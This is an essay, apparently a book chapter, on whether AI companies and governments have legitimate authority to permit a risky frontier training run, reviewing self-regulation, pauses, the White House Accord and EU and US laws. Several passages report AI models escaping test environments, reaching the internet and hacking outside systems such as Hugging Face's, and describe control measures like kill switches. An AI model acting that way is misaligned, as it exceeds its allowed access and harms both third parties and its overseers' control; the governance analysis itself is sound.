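Many developers would say they have no real choice, because if they stop, a rival will build the same system, perhaps with less care. Häggström lists this among the likely motives of the leading companies and quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible".

The argument that a rival would build it anyway is hard to combine with the argument from benefits. If a rival would build the same system six months later, the rival's system would bring the cures too. A company cannot take credit for 75 million lives saved while dismissing the 1% risk because a rival would have imposed it anyway. It can claim only the difference its own run makes, such as medicines that arrive six months earlier or a lower chance of disaster.

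The better version of the argument is about necessity, and it might work like Pettit's account of the state. A state could in principle give up its power, but none dares to because other states might take over its people and territory. Pettit concludes in a footnote that a state has no acceptable alternative to remaining in existence. Remaining in existence is therefore not a voluntary choice, and a state does not impose its will on its citizens simply by doing so. A developer could likewise say that it has no acceptable alternative to staying in the race, because leaving would let someone worse shape the future.

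However, a company that leaves the AI race loses much less than a state that disbands. Its investors might lose a lot of money, but its staff could find other work and its customers could go elsewhere. People whose state has collapsed may have nobody to protect them. Governments have the strongest claim of necessity, because they might fear falling under the power of a rival with better AI.

The AI race may also be easier to end than the system of states. Pettit considers that system close to irreversible, partly because there is no agent anyone could call on to end it. There are only a few leading AI companies, and people know who runs them. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman backed the call the same day, according to Stanciuc. Slowing down is much harder than supporting a slowdown, and each company may still be waiting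 for the others. But since the industry's leaders can call for a slowdown together, there is at least some prospect that they will choose one.

The companies' history suggests that appeals to the race helped create it. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but did not trust DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI then began out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company could sincerely believe it was responding to a race others had started, while giving those others another rival to outrun.

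The founders may have been right to distrust one another, and a careful newcomer might improve an industry that would have existed without it, by inventing safety methods that others copy or by persuading legislators to act. The history shows that people who described the race as inevitable helped create it through their own decisions, but not that they were wrong to join.

When the rivals are countries, the argument is usually "but China". Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks China would race knowing that disaster was likely, but Chinese leaders might believe the risk was small, as many Americans do. Each country would then have some reason to fear the other's optimism. An agreement could remove much of that fear if inspectors could check that both sides were keeping it. A government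 that cites the race therefore has good reason to find out whether such inspections would work.

Even if a company could not avoid racing, that would excuse only part of what it does. Pettit thinks a state need not justify existing but must justify how it uses its power. Similarly, the company would still have to justify skipping a safety test or keeping its results secret.

### Does taking part lower the risk?

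A company that joins the AI race to make it safer is claiming that its participation will reduce the total risk. Suppose a reckless rival plans a training run with a 5% risk of extinction, and the careful company's own run carries a 1% risk. The total risk falls from 5% to 1% if the careful company's run leads the rival to cancel its own, but rises to almost 6% if the rival goes ahead anyway. The careful company therefore lowers the total risk only if its run has at least about a 19% chance of stopping the rival.

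Competition could make that harder. If the rival hurried in response and its risk rose to 7%, the careful company would need at least a 42% chance of stopping it. A more modest success, such as getting the rival to adopt better safeguards, would also count, but only if it lowered the rival's risk by more than the 1% risk added by the careful company's own run.

The company's confidence that it is more careful than its rivals is weak evidence, because every competitor can feel the same confidence and at most one of them can be the safest. Investigators could get better evidence by comparing the timing and safeguards of rivals' projects before and after the company released a model, and independent experts could compare the dangers of their systems. The effect of a release would be hard to isolate because rivals respond to many things at once, but the company could help by publishing its predictions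 in advance. If it predicted that its training run would make rivals more careful and they sped up instead, it should reconsider before starting another.

Häggström compares a company that races because others would race anyway to a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. A company that wants to escape this dilemma should welcome an enforceable limit that also binds its rivals. It may have good grounds for opposing a particular bill, perhaps because foreign rivals could ignore it. But if it opposes every limit that would bind it and all its rivals, it can no longer say that it races only because the others do.

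## Which of these standards do AI companies meet?

AI companies already accept some limits on their own work. They publish safety rules, let selected outsiders examine their models, and have sometimes stopped training. Whether these limits give them any standing to start the 1% training run depends on who receives evidence of danger, who may challenge the decision, who can stop the run, and who can change the rules. If the company holds all of these powers itself, the limits may still make people safer, but only for as long as the company keeps them.

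### Ratings from April 2026

In April 2026 Rost rated six ways of overseeing AI, asking the same questions about each and citing public documents for the answers. Rost uses "legitimacy" narrowly, to mean that those in charge give reasons that the people bound by a decision could accept, which is close to public justification. Rost follows Bovens in defining accountability and Pettit in defining non-domination. "Corrigibility" means that outsiders can correct or halt an AI system. "Subsidiarity" means that the lowest level of authority able to decide well makes the decision, and "resilience" means that the arrangement can survive one part failing.

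| Dimension | Sentencing software in US courts | US regulation of AI medical devices | EU AI Act | Nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary promises by AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
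| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The companies' promises fail on four of the six dimensions, more than any other arrangement. Companies write the promises, choose the tests and grade the results themselves. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, some outsiders thought the changes weakened it, but no outside body could demand an explanation.

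Rost made these judgments alone and accepts that another analyst might rate the borderline cases differently. Rost also cannot tell whether the companies' promises score poorly because the institutions are weak or because such capable AI is hard to check. Some failing grades were almost inevitable, because nobody else can enforce a promise that a company can withdraw, however well the company behaves.

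The ratings suggest that being public is not enough if an overseer has no power to compel. The UK institute, a government body that tests models before release, does worse than the companies on corrigibility because it cannot halt any model, whereas a company can halt its own. The American medical regulator does well because it can recall a device.

The companies have done a good deal since April, so the ratings need checking against newer arrangements.

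### Rules that companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a company's published account of the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it will require. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. This second rule is the relevant one for the training run because it applies even if the company plans no release.

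An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The people who want a training run to succeed therefore also decide whether its safeguards are good enough. They have wide discretion, since one manager might accept a 1% risk while another might insist on one in a million. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

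Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its own, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). According to *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, an online forum post, Anthropic gave up a central commitment, its safety guarantee for new models, because of competition.

Some rewriting is sensible, because the rules from 2023 dealt with dangers that were then hypothetical. OpenAI also says its new rules will require more. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed anyone outside the company to agree to the changes, and people who relied on Anthropic's old guarantee had no way to keep it in force.

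### Two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused part of its work. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, which followed two warnings. During a security test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. There was also early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the models it planned to release next. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

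In the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

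Someone still has to order a stop. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alarms, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the work if they could not. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but an hour might pass before anyone gives an order that takes 35 seconds to carry out. Monitoring now also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

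These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop its own run, at least for a while and at some loss to itself. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. After the first pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. That may have been true, but the people at risk could not make Anthropic prove it.

### Safety cases and release reviews

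A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since new abilities make AI harder to assess than aircraft or reactors. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that it required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

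A safety case could contribute a lot to public justification, because critics could challenge particular steps of the company's argument, but only if they can see it. The safety case would also have to be reviewed before training, not just before release, to protect people from an accident during training.

Nuclear operators submit their safety arguments to a regulator that can refuse them, while OpenAI writes its own and decides whether to accept them. Its reviewers may be honest and strict, but there is no tribunal where someone like the woman who argued against the run could challenge OpenAI's decision.

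### What outsiders get to see

Anthropic's incident reports are more critical of the company than most corporate disclosures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but in its September 2026 assessment it still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

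Other developers can learn from this information about near misses. However, Anthropic both supplied the facts and judged them. Full accountability would also need a forum that could ask why the environment was connected to the internet and penalise a bad answer.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that began examining the company's models and safeguards in November 2026. The terms cover conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilot is still an improvement on having no outside assessors, because it makes it harder for the company to fool itself or the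 public about its tests, but the assessors have no power to forbid a training run.

Employees see more of a company's work than any assessor does. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 staff resignations and warnings from former researchers preceded Altman's suggestion that rival laboratories might pause together. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is correct, the evidence reached the people with the power to act, but nobody could make them act on it.

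On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

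"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But they have also seen test results that almost nobody else has. Anthropic's answer is fair, but it is awkward for every company that relies on release reviews, because a model can endanger people outside the company even if it is never offered to them.

### Trustees and a foundation

Both companies have also put their managers under people with duties other than making money. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in 2023, has five members with no financial stake in the company and gradually gains the power to choose a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

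A trustee with nothing to gain from a training run can weigh the risk to strangers' lives more fairly than an investor can, but those strangers still have no say in the decision. They cannot appoint, question or vote out a trustee. The trust also acts through the board, so it could replace directors who approved a reckless run, but perhaps not before the run had finished.

OpenAI's structure gives public officials a role in overseeing the company. Since the company restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court to hold the Foundation to its charitable purpose.

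That purpose is to ensure that very capable AI "benefits all of humanity", so the farmer in Kenya is formally one of the people the Foundation exists to benefit. But she cannot bring the case herself, and the two officials who can bring it answer to voters in states with about 0.5% of the world's population. Most members of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, which makes it harder for one board to check the other.

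Formal powers may also fail in practice. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff may have been right to oppose the dismissal, which the board barely explained. But a board that cannot remove a chief executive would probably struggle to cancel a training run that the company's future depended on.

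### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them:

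1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord improves on many company policies by covering training as well as release, and by letting the auditor report to the board without going through the managers of the training run. A committee that took its work seriously could stop a dangerous project.

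It could also let the project go ahead, and nothing more would happen, because the accord creates no new legal requirements. Suppose an auditor told the committee that the controls on the 1% run did not work, and the committee approved the run anyway. The company would have broken a promise to the president, but regulators could not fine it under the accord, nor could members of the public take it to court. If the company also chose and paid the auditor, it could choose a more lenient one next time.

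Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". A moral commitment has some force, since journalists can now cite the six signatures when they question any company that has no auditor. But reputational accountability works best on firms that sell to the public and on failures that the public can see.

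The accord also leaves room for later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They had complained that antitrust law made such meetings risky. If the meetings produce strict common rules, those rules could reduce the competitive pressure that each company gives as its reason for not stopping.

### A self-regulator without a supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a body that could write such rules, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to open by early 2027. The Information first reported the plan in September 2026, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The authority's rules would cover pre-release tests, reports of safety incidents and the accreditation of outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies have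 not yet said how the authority would enforce these rules.

The new authority is modeled on FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund and which polices them. Industry members helped FINRA and its predecessors write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations, and discipline or expel offenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over important decisions (Cato Institute, 2026). The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business, but an AI company expelled from the new authority could keep training models.

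Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the planned authority has no equivalent overseer. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll may not show support for the planned authority, because three companies design and pay for it.

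The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft presidential order failed to win enough support within the administration. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the plan, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Even without a supervisor, the authority could improve on separate company policies. A company can loosen its own framework whenever it likes, but it might need its rivals' consent to loosen a shared standard, and they would have a reason to refuse. This check could fail if the companies all wanted the same thing. If three companies each planned a 1% run, they could agree that 1% was acceptable, and the people at risk would have no seat from which to object. 李 reports a separate worry that the standards could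 shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

The pool of independent experts is also small. The working group considered the founder of METR and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board as scientific advisers, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. METR is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Both candidates may be excellent choices, but if the same few experts write the standards, test the models and advise the companies, somebody else needs to check their work.

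| Arrangement | Who receives the evidence? | Who may challenge? | Who can stop a run? | Who can change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework and reviews | Staff, a board committee and chosen assessors | Staff and assessors, within agreed terms | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's trust (2023 terms) | Trustees | Trustees, through the board | The board | A large majority of shareholders |
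| OpenAI's nonprofit control | The Foundation's safety committee | The committee and two attorneys general | The company's board; the committee can halt a release | The Foundation, subject to its legal commitments |
| White House Accord | Auditors and a board committee | Auditors, by reporting to the committee | The company | The signatories |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

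Apart from the two attorneys general, everyone in the settled rows belongs to a company, owns part of one, sits on a body a company set up, or has signed an agreement with one. People in other countries do not appear at all.

### The companies' defence

The companies can reply that the law required very little of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, says that some of its internal practices go beyond current law. The Future of Life Institute, often a critic, credits Anthropic with leading the industry on transparency because it publishes both the principles and the standing instructions that guide its models.

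AI companies have also given up sales. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first offered its model Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners, and had added another 150 organisations by June 2026. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. A company that cared only about revenue would probably not have made these decisions. But both came after training, so they protected people more from misuse or a badly behaved product than from the risks of the training run itself.

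Some AI companies have asked for outside control, which is the strongest point in their favor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal governance of AI in June 2026, according to Thomas (2026). The next month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a federally supervised standards body modeled on FINRA. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments "to act urgently". It would be unfair to blame these three companies for the lack of a supervisor that they requested and other companies opposed.

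A developer's request for a regulator is evidence of good faith, and it gives people a reason to trust the developer more than a rival that fights every rule. But the request does not authorise the developer's training runs while there is no regulator. Similarly, a learner who applies for a driving test and finds the test centre closed has done nothing wrong and has a good complaint against the government, but still has no licence.

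A developer might answthat it is hard to wait for a licence when competitors do not. A laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, as OpenAI argued when it called for shared limits in late November. Under its proposal, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building models beyond an agreed level of ability. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should lie or how a company would pass. The safety of a training run would depend on those details, but a company that wants its rivals to help settle them is at least no longer treating the race as inevitable.

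### What a company can do alone

A company can give reasons without anyone's permission. Months before the run, it could publish the notice that challengers would need, even if no law required one. It could report near misses on a fixed timetable, so that managers could not hold back the embarrassing ones. It could also let outside assessors choose their own questions and publish their conclusions without the company's approval, except for details that would help an attacker. Each step would take some time and cause some embarrassment, but would burden the company much less than cancelling the run.

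Stop rules are harder, because a company has the strongest reason to break them after it has spent billions of dollars. It could write the rule into a contract. For example, it might agree to stop a training run if the model copied itself out of a test environment, and give an outside body the right to seek a court order if the company carried on. A court order would probably work better than a penalty, because a company that expected to make $50 billion from the run would not stop to avoid losing a $5 billion deposit.

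A company that fears falling behind its rivals could make the rule conditional on their accepting it too. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop at a certain level of risk once OpenAI and Google have signed the same contract. Anthropic would lose nothing if they refused, and the promise would show which companies are racing only because the others are. The companies would need antitrust advice first, and they would have to agree on how to measure the risk.

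Such a contract would create a body that the company could no longer overrule. But that body would not be a forum with a mandate from the people at risk, because the company would have picked it and written its terms. The contract would also bind only those who signed it, so a rival could still start an identical run.

No private agreement can fill those gaps, because a company cannot give away authority it never had over its rivals or over strangers' lives. Somebody else has to give a public forum its powers, but a company can make the forum easier to create by supporting laws that would bind its own conduct, offering its test results, and agreeing to pay for inspectors it does not choose.

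## Which of these standards can governments meet?

A legislature can forbid the 1% training run to every developer in the country, while a contract among companies binds only those that sign it. Courts can make managers hand over test results and answer questions under oath. Legislators debate their laws in public, and voters who dislike the result can replace the legislators.

With these powers, a democratic government could meet most of the tests within its own borders. An agency could license training runs as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, after a hearing that objectors can join. Judges could review its decisions, and the legislature could set the limit on risk and change it later.

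The difficulty is that a government can permit risks to people abroad, who cannot vote in its elections. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) observe in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that a democratic government is supposed to respond to its own people, not to everyone whose legitimate interests it seriously affects. The farmer in Kenya could die because of a run that Congress permitted, but a senator from Ohio would lose no votes for failing to consider her.

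### Laws about the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

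Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, restrict or recall the model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect shortly before then. It deferred the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The duties for the most capable models still apply.

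None of this would stop the training run. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore only keep the finished model out of Europe, which would not help Europeans if the accident happened in Texas.

The right to challenge a developer is also narrow. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission. Citizens can complain to national authorities, but only the Commission enforces these duties. Rost considers the Act's democratic authorisation the strongest among the six arrangements in the comparison, because the European Parliament passed the Act after wide consultation. But Rost reports criticism that industry had better access than campaign groups when officials and experts drew up the code of practice for general-purpose models.

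California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers must publish a report before they release a new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about safety incidents and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

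Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, and the law protects employees who disclose serious dangers. But only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the reporting rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is a millionth of the value of the $1 trillion company. Nobody can use the law to block a run or a release.

New York came closer to such a power. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and made the bill more like California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them.

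These laws mainly supply information, the first of the three parts of accountability. Starting there is sensible because a legislature can hardly limit risks that nobody has described to it. Disclosure also gives critics specific statements to quote. But a company could comply with both state laws, publish an honest risk estimate of 1%, and still start the run.

### What Washington might do

Federal law could override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress has not overridden either law.

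Trump's own rules for frontier models are voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, and officials decide through a classified process which models it covers. In practice, the government has more power than this suggests. It held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, and many countries then sought reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. The government can therefore delay a release, but outsiders can't easily tell what would lead it to do so.

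The main safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

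The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Suppose the Commerce Department went to court over the training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Eight billion deaths would easily meet the draft's threshold for harm, and a model escaping control is one of the causes it lists. But a judge could reasonably find that a 1% chance of disaster is not "imminent". The test also covers only a model's release or use, so the department might have to wait until training was over. Because the draft sets a low threshold for harm but a high one for likelihood, it is much better suited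 to an imminent cyberattack than to a small chance of extinction.

The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a company that wants to build a reactor must show that the reactor will be safe. There is a fair argument for making the government go to court first, because a president who disliked a company could otherwise block its models on a pretext, and the company has as good a claim as anyone to protection from an official's arbitrary power. But a licensing law could provide that protection by letting developers appeal to a court when the agency refuses them a license, while still requiring them to show that their models are safe.

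Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Outside evaluators would need no licence and could take payment from the developers they check. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told legislators that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

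A company may suggest a law. Critics were able to contest this one before Congress acted on it, but only because somebody leaked the text.

| Law or proposal | Who receives the evidence? | Who may bring a challenge? | Who can stop training? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Businesses that use the model; scientists, by alert | Nobody | The Commission, within the EU |
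| California's SB 53 | The public and a state office | The attorney general | Nobody | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public and a state office | The attorney general | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators; the Commerce Department, if danger is imminent | The Commerce Department | Nobody | A federal court |

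Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must start again in the next one. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda. A new bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

### Referee and sponsor

Some governments that could restrain AI development are also speeding it up. Austin recounts that before the White House Accord, Trump warned developers that slowing down could expose them to "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency was investigating several signatories for possible consumer harm. An agency official said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." Days later the chairman joined Trump's task force on relations with the same companies.

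A government may promote an industry it also regulates, as governments do with medicines. This becomes a problem when the people who judge a project's safety would suffer for rejecting it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, so in the 1970s Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A similar split would help with AI, although recent orders for the NRC to encourage nuclear power show that a later president can weaken the separation.

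Sponsorship also changes who is imposing the risk. If a company wanted to delay its training run and the government threatened to prosecute it for delaying, the government would bear much of the responsibility for the run. It could no longer claim to be the neutral body whose permission gives the company standing. The government would have to justify the run to foreigners as well as citizens, and the losers of the race could not be expected to accept its wish to win as a justification.

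A threat of prison for pausing would partly excuse the company, because its managers would have less choice than managers who fear losing customers. But OpenAI paused some of its training around the same time, so any such threat did not rule out every delay.

A government that fears a hostile country's AI has a better reason to race, but secrecy would make the threat hard to check. A committee of security-cleared legislators from all parties, with its own technical staff, could at least test the claim before the government acted on it.

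### What have voters agreed to?

Politicians and campaigners on every side often cite public opinion. Austin reports that 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favour pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. In the poll mentioned earlier, 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

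The wording of the survey questions leaves it unclear exactly what people support. The 86% accepted a trade-off, which is more informative than simple approval of safety, but a slowdown could last a month or ten years. The patient who has one year to live might accept a one-month slowdown but not a ten-year one. Someone who supports a pause on both AI development and data centers could fear extinction or a higher electricity bill. People who want immediate regulation may want anything from labels on fake videos to a ban on the most capable systems.

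These polls count against the claim that the public is eager to take the gamble. But they are not a public decision against it, just as the opposite figures would not have been a decision in favour, because the people polled did not hear evidence about a particular risk or choose between definite alternatives.

An election decides who will make decisions, not what they will decide. A voter who supported a candidate because of health care has not agreed to a training run that the candidate later allows. Häggström asked for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. The November 2026 elections came a little closer to meeting the first condition, since candidates of both parties talked about AI, but according to WilmerHale they focused on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means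 for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The new Congress will nonetheless have the authority to settle the question for Americans. It could hold hearings, debate how much risk of extinction is acceptable and for what benefits, and pass a law that sets the limit. A training run that met the limit would then have specific public permission, which it can't get from a poll or an election, but Congress represents only about 4% of the people at risk.

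### Who could decide for everyone?

International institutions make rules for people who never voted for them, and Buchanan and Keohane ask what could give these institutions the right to do so. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because a tyrannical government has no legitimacy to pass on. If every state had to consent, tyrannies could also veto whatever they disliked. Democracies are better placed to confer legitimacy, but a democracy may be too poor to stay out of an institution, and people who live under dictatorships would have no voice. A global democracy would include them, but the world has no common electorate and very little common public debate.

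The two authors propose a "Complex Standard" instead. It still requires the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights, perhaps through treaties that members must reaffirm from time to time. This requirement is a strong presumption with exceptions. A democracy waging an unjust war, for example, cannot make an institution illegitimate by objecting to its efforts to stop the war. By the same reasoning, a democracy that refused any limit on its own dangerous training runs could not make an AI agency illegitimate merely by staying out.

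Three further criteria concern what the institution does:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** it must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct must not depart flagrantly from its own procedures and goals.

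Their example of lost integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil in the 1990s to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN bodies did not follow their own oversight rules.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to justify its main policies in public and to give critics the information they need to dispute them. Critics must be able to question the institution's goals and whom it answers to, as well as whether it is doing its job. If an institution withholds this information, outsiders may reasonably suspect that it doesn't meet the criteria.

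An institution can fall short on one criterion and still have some claim to legitimacy, especially if it protects basic rights and the alternative is grim. This makes the standard easier to use than one that requires a world parliament. But people can disagree about how much good an institution must do to make up for a failing, and those who fear AI most will be the most willing to excuse an agency that controls it.

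### Two days in Geneva

On 6 and 7 July 2026, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, together with companies, campaign groups and academics. It followed six months of consultation that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Kenya, which has no seat on any company's board, had one at the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

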